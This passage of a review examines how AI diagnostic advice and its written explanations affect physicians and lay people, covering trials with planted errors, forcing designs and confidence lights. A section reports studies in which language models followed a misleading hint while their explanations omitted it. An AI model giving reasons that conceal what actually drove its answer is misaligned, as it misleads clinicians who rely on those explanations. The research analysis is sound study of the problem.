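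Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice earned 84.9% of the available points for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three vignettes without inserted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about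 37 points on the other three.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), states that the scoring method required physicians to name three possible diagnoses for each case and list findings for and against each one. The errors still misled many of them, even though they had to look for evidence against the diagnosis they preferred, which is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias.

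The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot establish whether training helps. It also cannot establish whether ChatGPT's written reasons caused the harm, because no group saw the same wrong diagnoses without them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a way of prompting them to scrutinise such advice.

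### Is the written reasoning faithful?

A clinician who checks every statement in an explanation may still not learn why the model gave its answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that written medical reasoning often does not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a good doctor would also score low on some of the tests they used.

The clearest evidence comes from adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, then added a hint to each question that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. About half of Claude's did,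 but Claude followed the hint about as often as the other models.

In a clinic, a doctor might type that she suspects a panic attack and receive a list of reasons why the symptoms fit one. If her suggestion had determined the answer, the explanation would falsely appear to be an independent second opinion. However, the hints in the experiment bluntly stated that a particular option was correct, and a model may respond differently to a doctor's tentative suspicion.

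Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the evidence the models cited had affected their answers. The models had to quote part of the question in each reasoning step. The researchers deleted one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed after only about 10% of the deletions.

That figure is less damning than it seems because, as Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge, deleting one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the cited evidence matters. A passage can contribute to an answer even if the answer stays the same without it. Similarly, if a man has crushing chest pain, sweating and a raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), the sweating supports a diagnosis of heart attack, but a doctor would still make that diagnosis without knowing about it.

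They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong, and take this as a sign that the reasoning was a justification added after the fact. But each model had given only 8 to 14 wrong answers before the deletions. Average accuracy fell slightly afterward, so the deletions must have made more answers wrong than they corrected.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using 150 exam questions and six models, most of them fairly small. Deleting a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lower when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

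A more ordinary explanation is that wrong answers are less stable. A model that is unsure will often change its answer after any edit, which would raise its faithfulness score on this test. Consistent with this, models scored lower on easier questions and on questions where they gave the same answer every time. The test seems to measure how easily an answer changes as well as how faithful its explanation is.

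In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details to see whether language models' written reasoning changed. For example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug as its answer. After 72.9% of such edits, the models neither mentioned the new detail nor changed their answer.

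Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. An explanation can also reasonably leave out the new detail, such as a patient's age, if it has no bearing on the question. The mountain sickness example is more worrying, because the model's text described a different condition from the one in the question.

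Xu and colleagues also found that cutting or corrupting the written reasoning barely changed accuracy, and that models were about as accurate when they answered without writing any reasoning. This suggests the models did not need the text to reach their answers. But most of the models were small, and the researchers couldn't see the reasoning of the three commercial ones. The results may not apply to the much larger models that doctors could use in late 2026.

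In all of these experiments, researchers changed a model's input or its written reasoning and observed the output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had compared a model's internal computations with its written reasoning.

An explanation's faithfulness to how the model reached its answer matters more for some uses than for others. If the explanation reminds a clinician that two of a patient's drugs interact, she can look up the interaction and act on it, even if the interaction played no part in the model's answer. But if she sees sensible reasoning about one patient and concludes that the model will handle the next one equally well, she is relying on the explanation being faithful.

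### Reasoning text and deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, November 2026) argues that even well-informed doctors may defer to a model because its text reads like an expert's thoughts. According to the paper, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" encourage users to see the system as something that thinks. Users defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do, since they would not ask just any thinking person to calculate a drug dose.

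A clinician who believes this may stop weighing the evidence herself. Lack and colleagues cite a study in paediatric care in which some participants saw explanations that conflicted with known medical facts. Under the checking view, this should have made them distrust the model, but they reported thinking that it "must know something I don't".

Lack and colleagues present no new experiment, and they state that written reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. One testable implication of their argument is that the same text should persuade doctors more when they believe the system is an expert than when they believe it is mediocre. The evidence they cite suggests that deference depends on the reader and the situation. In one experiment, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians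 also deferred strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view.

They nevertheless recommend that developers and trainers actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. The evidence for this recommendation is mixed. They cite the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which did not clearly show that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. The results from Wuhan support the recommendation better, though the participants were students. The radiology experiment counts somewhat against it, because radiologists who saw long explanations made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw plain answers and followed wrong ones about as often.

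Lack and colleagues argue more convincingly that making the reasoning faithful would not solve the problem. A faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer helps only if the doctor recognises that the reasons are bad, and many clinicians who saw heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did not.

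## Whether findings from lay participants carry over to clinicians

Lay people often accept wrong advice from an AI system, and experiments have found that clinicians do too. It is much less certain that written explanations mislead doctors as much as they mislead lay people. A large skin-disease experiment published in 2026 appears to show that doctors resist them, but those doctors gave so few right answers on their own that wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

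### Why most participants were not clinicians

Most research on AI explanations has used crowd workers, people paid to do short online tasks, because they are cheaper and easier to recruit than clinicians. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recruited 623 lay people in six weeks through Facebook and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They then needed twelve weeks, two medical centres and four online medical platforms to recruit 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, wanted 128 radiologists and 128 other physicians but got 106 and 117, even though they had limited the experiment to eight cases so that enough doctors would finish it.

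The effects of explanations are usually small, so researchers may need hundreds of participants to detect them. Researchers can recruit that many lay people through a crowd-work site on a modest budget.

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out three ways to evaluate explanations. Researchers can test the intended users on the real task, test lay people on a simplified task, or score the explanations with a formal measure and no human participants. A simplified task suits general questions, such as whether people can follow a certain format. But it can leave out whatever decides the outcome in practice, such as the user's training. A radiologist can check a highlighted rib against years of training that a crowd worker shown a highlighted word in a hotel review has no equivalent for.

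By this standard, many experiments with clinicians are also simplified. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment diagnosed skin diseases from a single photograph, without a medical history or a chance to examine the patient.

### What the crowd experiments found

Three experiments with crowdworkers shaped the field's expectations. In one of them, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and participants did no better with explanations than with just the AI's answer and a confidence score.

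The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how the model calculated its estimates understood it better, but they were no better at judging when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

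Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In mazes like those in Fok and Weld's argument, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

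Newer experiments suggest that much depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) with the explanation, but confidence rose only after the explanation. Clinicians in the first melanoma experiment showed almost the same pattern.

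Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other people LSAT questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and found the right answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With a written explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

The checking view predicts this pattern, but few experiments have found it. However, each condition had only 20 people. The paper reports identical test statistics for total accuracy and for recovery from wrong answers, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The gain in total accuracy is the more reliable result because separate pairwise tests support it.

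On the visual puzzles, written explanations showed the opposite tendency. In a study of 100 people, those who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for each option, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055 across all conditions).

Explanations may have worked so well on LSAT questions because each question contains everything the reader needs to check an argument about it. Checking an argument about a medical case requires outside knowledge. To reject a bad reason, the medical students in Wuhan had to know something about the disease that the case did not state, and explanations made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. So the LSAT result probably applies to clinicians only when they can check the explanation against the patient's chart.

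### One system, tested on lay people and physicians

Xu and colleagues tested similar AI tools on lay people and on physicians. The figures here come from their preprint. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, and the lead author's summary of the published results, reported by Columbia DBMI, gives the same two main figures for lay people.

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The physicians and students had the harder task of typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of those photographs.

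The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The plainest showed the AI's diagnosis and a confidence score. The others added a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first.

An image model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a separate language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain why. The explanations were therefore not faithful to the image model, much like those from the separate text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. When the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their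 instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from participants' unaided answers.

| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
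| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Most of the 13.4 and 21.1 figures came from the AI's diagnosis rather than its explanation. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but together they widened the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points, which was significant (p = 0.032) and fits the persuasion view.

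Based on these two figures, a written explanation would help lay people overall if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so lay people gained the most from this display even though it also misled them the most. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that wrong advice hurt lay people more than right advice helped them, and that they gained overall only because the model was very good (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

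Lay people also seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from a written explanation than from a heat map.

The order of the displays was reversed for physicians, whose first diagnoses improved least with written explanations and most with the diagnosis alone. Physicians gained 8.1 points less with written explanations than with the diagnosis alone, but the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The paper gives a p-value of 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a table, and neither is close to significance. Zewe's report that physicians performed best without an explanation is therefore too strong. If any of the three diagnoses counts, physicians gained most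 with heat maps.

Written explanations may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without assistance, the more confident physicians were hardly more accurate than the others (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. This would be useful if the result held up in a larger sample, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist.

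### Did expertise protect the physicians?

When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical knowledge acts as a "cognitive firewall". In their view, lay people use the explanation to form an opinion, while physicians use it to check one they already have.

But the physicians' own opinions were usually wrong. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for lay people on their much easier task. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by making people give up right answers:

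fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong = share right unaided × share of those right answers given up

The formula leaves out the few people who might correct themselves after seeing wrong advice. If the photographs that fooled the AI were as easy as the others, lay people who saw written explanations gave up about 30% of their right answers (30% of 70% is 21 points). Physicians had only 11.5% of answers right to begin with, so giving up the same share would lower their accuracy by about 3.5 points, and giving up every right answer would lower it by 11.5.

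The experiment was far too small to detect a loss of 3.5 points. Only participants who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis gave an unaided answer for comparison. If half of the physicians did so, each display had about 19 of them, who together saw about 48 wrong diagnoses. If 11.5% of their unaided answers in those cases were right, they would have had five or six right answers to lose.

The direct comparison between displays is equally imprecise. When the AI was wrong, physicians with written explanations did 2.8 points better than those with the diagnosis alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. Written explanations did about six points of extra harm to lay people, which is within that interval, so the result does not rule out that physicians are just as easy to mislead.

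The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with about 79% if they had copied the AI. About 60% had the right diagnosis somewhere among their three, which suggests that many listed the AI's diagnosis but did not put it first. Someone who is slow to accept any advice will also resist bad advice, whether or not they recognise it as bad.

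It is also not certain that everyone counted as a physician was one. The analysis of the physicians includes an "under 18" age group, so at least one of them must have given that as their age. This may be a single careless answer, but it shows how hard it is to verify professionals online.

### Physicians and students on the same task

The medical students are a better comparison group than the lay people, because they saw the same kinds of photographs and the same AI as the physicians. Xu and colleagues report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is reasonable evidence that more experienced clinicians are more reluctant to follow an AI, but weaker evidence that they are better at telling good advice from bad, since the physicians also followed less of the good advice.

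The formal test used a measure that favours the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). But a participant can miss all of those cases without being influenced by the AI. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time and sees two or three such cases has roughly a three in four chance of missing them all.

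If the students were slightly less accurate without the AI, more of them would have counted as deferential even if they had ignored it. By the same calculation, an unaided accuracy of about 8% instead of 11.5% would produce the whole difference.

This flaw also affects the paper's finding that deferential people had lower initial accuracy. Among lay people, the deferential group was right 65.8% of the time unaided, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Zewe reports this as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less accurate participants would have missed more of the cases the AI got wrong even without its advice. Counting only those who changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one would avoid the problem.

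Other characteristics mattered at least as much as being a physician. Among physicians and students together, those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential. Those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer, were also less likely to be deferential, by 4.4 points for each additional point on the test. Resistance to bad advice may therefore come partly from a habit of questioning first impressions, which varies among both doctors and lay people.

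### Seeing the AI's diagnosis first

Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters if participants answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. One group gave a diagnosis, saw the advice and answered again. The other saw the advice before answering, then reconsidered after the researchers had hidden it. Both groups answered twice, so the second group did not simply have less time to think.

Answering before seeing the AI made no measurable difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered first scored 0.5 points higher than those who saw the AI first (confidence interval from 1.7 lower to 2.6 higher), and physicians who answered first scored 2.0 points lower (from 9.1 lower to 5.0 higher). Chance could easily explain both differences, but only the estimate for lay people is fairly precise.

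The paper nevertheless recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Its main evidence is that seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group with written explanations, but it fell to 12.1 points (p = 0.150) after adjustment for differences between participants. Physicians who saw only the diagnosis showed no increase.

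Columbia DBMI describes "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw the explanation first, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measure used works poorly for physicians. An early explanation may still anchor doctors, and the estimates are in that direction. However, this experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the order would improve their diagnoses.

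### Radiologists with right and wrong advice

An earlier experiment tested the role of expertise in a task clinicians could do well. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Everyone saw advice before answering, and it was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no significant difference to participants' accuracy.

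Radiologists' accuracy was 40.1 percentage points higher with correct advice than with incorrect advice, compared with a gap of 37.5 points for the other physicians. If specialist training had protected radiologists from incorrect advice, their gap should have been clearly smaller.

Radiologists did better with wrong advice in absolute terms. About 28% of them rejected it in both cases, compared with 17% of the other physicians. About 28% of radiologists failed both cases, compared with 42% of the others. These shares imply that radiologists were right about half the time after wrong advice and the others about 38% of the time. But radiologists were also more accurate after right advice, so expertise seems to have raised their accuracy in general, while their accuracy still depended on the advice almost as much as the other physicians' did.

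No group worked without advice, so the experiment does not show how much of each gap came from the harm of wrong advice and how much from the benefit of right advice. A radiologist who failed both cases might have failed them without advice. Still, radiologists had many more right answers that wrong advice could overturn than Xu and colleagues' physicians did, so the large gap makes it hard to believe that expertise generally protects against wrong advice. Biased models also misled the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, who were usually right on their own.

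The radiologists did notice that something was wrong, rating wrong advice one point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. The radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but they followed it just as much. Both results are further evidence that clinicians' opinions of advice poorly predict whether they will follow it.

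Wrong advice seemed to matter most in two cases where the disease was in a known blind spot, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Experts can use their knowledge to reject wrong advice only if they look in the right place, and advice that points elsewhere may stop them from looking there.

The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues concerns wrong advice in general, because it did not vary the explanations. The participants were also fairly junior. The radiologists averaged about seven years of experience, and two thirds were aged 25 to 34.

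### Do explanations help non-specialists more?

Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment varied whether diagnostic advice came with an explanation. In the experiment, 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice. In half of the cases, arrows pointed to the area on which the suggested diagnosis was based. The analysis covered six cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault hid the arrows on another.

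Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). These gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the published p-values imply that a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Arrows probably helped physicians in general, but the experiment does not show that they helped non-radiologists more, although the paper's title and summary present the benefit as mainly for that group.

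Radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice they thought came from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for non-radiologists. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too. Gaube and colleagues suggest that harder cases might show a benefit for specialists, but note that artificially hard cases would be less like ordinary work.

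All the advice in this experiment was right, and participants answered by saying whether they agreed with it, so "accuracy" measured only how often they agreed. Arrows would have raised it whether they drew attention to real disease or merely made the advice look more authoritative. The researchers expect that their participants would have failed to reject wrong advice, as the 2021 participants did.

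Other experiments have not found a consistent difference between specialists and non-specialists. In the second melanoma experiment, by Chanda and colleagues, 34 dermatologists improved with explanations and 20 got worse, with no clear link to their self-reported expertise. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors who predicted patients' outcomes, first alone and then with a model's prediction and feature importance. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 68% to 83% among specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so the gains could have come entirely from the prediction.

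The evidence so far is too imprecise to show whether specialists benefit most from explanations, as the checking view predicts, or least, as the redundancy view predicts.

### What carries over and why

The best-supported finding for both lay people and clinicians is that an AI system's recommendation changes their decisions more than its explanation does. This finding appears in studies of visual puzzles, skin photographs, brain scans and sepsis prescriptions, with participants from crowd workers to consultants. Both groups also report attitudes that do not match their behaviour. These findings do not seem to depend much on what people know, so researchers can reasonably use lay participants to study them.

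Whether an explanation exposes an error depends heavily on the reader's prior knowledge. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can often tell whether it is irregular enough to matter, which a lay person cannot easily do. Experiments with lay participants therefore probably overestimate how often clinicians accept plainly bad reasons. They may predict clinicians' behavior better when the reason is medically sound and only the conclusion is wrong, or when clinicians work outside their specialty, as primary care physicians do with rare skin diseases.

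Comparing results in percentage points is misleading when groups differ in baseline accuracy. A 21-point loss is possible among people who are right 70% of the time but not among people who are right 11.5% of the time, who have only 11.5 points to lose. RAIR and RSR are easier to compare, although they too can change with the difficulty of the cases and the accuracy of the AI.

Stakes and incentives also differ. Cohen and colleagues paid participants in their first puzzle study for each right answer, whereas Gaube and colleagues entered their physicians in a raffle regardless of how well they did. A crowd worker may check more carefully for a small bonus than a tired doctor does for an invented patient, though the doctor would presumably take more care with a real one.

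Doctors in practice are also accountable for their decisions, unlike the participants in these experiments. Accountability could make them check the AI's reasons more carefully, or it could make them more willing to follow the AI if they think a mistake would be easier to defend when the software had recommended it. Replacing lay participants with doctors in an online experiment does not settle this, because the doctors are not accountable for the outcome either.

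## Whether the order and form of advice change the result

An explanation may fail because its reasons are poor or because the doctor sees it at the wrong time or in the wrong form. The order seems to matter little, since clinicians in two experiments did about as well overall whether they diagnosed the patient before or after seeing the AI's answer. The form can matter more. Physicians scored higher when a coloured signal rated the advice they saw, and intensive care physicians chose better treatments when the AI recommended one plan than when it listed plans to avoid.

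### Cognitive forcing

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray may never form her own opinion. Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before accepting an easy answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules that require a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

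In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They tested three designs, in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, waited for the recommendation, or saw it only if they asked for it. The participants were lay people recruited online who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Participants followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when the recommendation and its explanation appeared immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and often found them frustrating or cumbersome.

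Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can worsen automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue, in which physicians see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

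A doctor who has committed to an answer may also want to defend it. Forcing doctors to commit before they see the AI's advice could therefore raise RSR but lower RAIR. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, she would lose more right answers by rejecting correct advice than she would save by rejecting wrong advice.

### Doctor first or AI first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of AI advice mattered for 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. They instructed GPT-4 to work as a collaborator. For each vignette, it offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps, and could then produce a table comparing its answers with the physician's, with criticisms of each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis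 first and 43 to write down their own answers first.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first earned 85% of the available points, and those who answered first earned 82%. Chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better for the AI-first group), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score closest to patient care, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (p = 0.026). This is some evidence against making physicians answer first, at least with an AI this good. Order also had no measurable effect on final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiment.

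Physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), but the difference could be due to chance. Six physicians in that group had not followed the instructions. Excluding them increased the gap to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it statistically significant. The physicians did not seem to mind, since 98% of those who answered first enjoyed working with the system, compared with 96% of the others. But they had all volunteered for a study of AI and may be more patient with it than their colleagues.

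The trial provides little evidence on whether forcing protects people from wrong advice, which is its main purpose. The AI scored 87% by itself, and the researchers did not plant any errors, so physicians could improve their scores by copying more of its answers. After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians in the answer-first group improved their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, which gives some indication of the risk from wrong advice. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group because they never gave an unaided answer.

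The order also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to disregard them while it formed its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of answer-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Everett and colleagues conclude that the physicians' answers sometimes anchored the model. A doctor who suspects a clot in the lung and finds it on the AI's list may take this as independent support even if the AI only repeated her suspicion. Designers could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

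Patients may still prefer doctors to make their own assessment before looking at an AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when physicians worked in this order.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi and colleagues tried to show physicians when to doubt the AI's advice instead of making them answer first. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with training in language models diagnosed six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating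 and a red, orange or green light.

Three language models each output a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light. According to the trial's registration, the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85% and the three ratings were 90%, 80% and 70%, the average would be 80% and the physician would see a red light.

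Physicians with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points. The light may therefore have prevented about half of that drop, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6-point gain covers vignettes with both right and wrong advice. If the light made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it also made physicians doubt some good advice, the gain when the advice was wrong must have been even larger. The combined score is not enough to determine whether the physicians became better at telling good advice from bad or just warier in general.

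This is still the best evidence that changing how advice is presented can help trained physicians when some of it is wrong. But the light probably helped by giving them new information, not by making them think more slowly, because a red light, unlike a heat map or a written justification, should appear more often when the AI is wrong.

The light may work less well outside the trial. Other models can probably detect errors inserted by researchers more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, because language models often share the same weaknesses. According to the registration, one of the three rating models was GPT-5.1 itself. If all three make the same mistake, the physician could see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which might be more persuasive than no light. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors would show how serious this problem is.

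Both of the team's trials also let physicians ignore the AI, much like the on-request design in *To Trust or to Think*. In the earlier trial, most physicians consulted it anyway, and the planted errors did a lot of harm. Making advice optional is therefore not enough to protect physicians from its errors.

### Examples to compare with the patient's X-ray

Another way to make doctors think is to give them material to check the AI's answer themselves. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray alongside four X-rays that other physicians had given the same diagnosis. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, the doctor sees four X-rays of collapsed lungs and decides whether her patient's X-ray resembles them. Unlike similar-case retrieval, the method selects images by diagnosis,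 not by their similarity to the patient's. It also avoids the risk of misrepresenting how the model works, because it includes no explanation of the model.

The experiment included 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each of four displays. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Physicians right when the AI was right | Physicians right when the AI was wrong |
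|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, accuracy was five points higher with examples than with the diagnosis alone, but the confidence intervals are about 25 points wide and overlap almost completely. The 70% that Solomon and colleagues describe as the highest "overall" accuracy covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Across all cases, the table implies accuracy of about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 67%.

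When the AI was wrong, examples helped no more than the diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues suggest that physicians then relied on their own expertise. But physicians got only 24% of these X-rays right without help, so, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, there were few right answers that wrong advice could change.

The paper also reports that examples were particularly useful to radiologists and to physicians with low confidence. These subgroup results are doubtful. With heat maps, radiologists scored about 20 points lower than other physicians, which is unexpected because radiologists are trained to read X-rays. Physicians also rated their confidence after seeing the advice, so the display itself could have affected who was classed as having low confidence. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment with local and global explanations, when the advice was right, physicians did worse with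 a typical example than with a box around the abnormality.

### One recommendation or several options

Many designers expect doctors to decide better if the software leaves more of the reasoning to them. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) argues that AI for sepsis should fit the way clinicians think and respect their abilities. The software can do this by offering options instead of a single recommendation, because a physician who has to choose cannot simply accept a bad plan.

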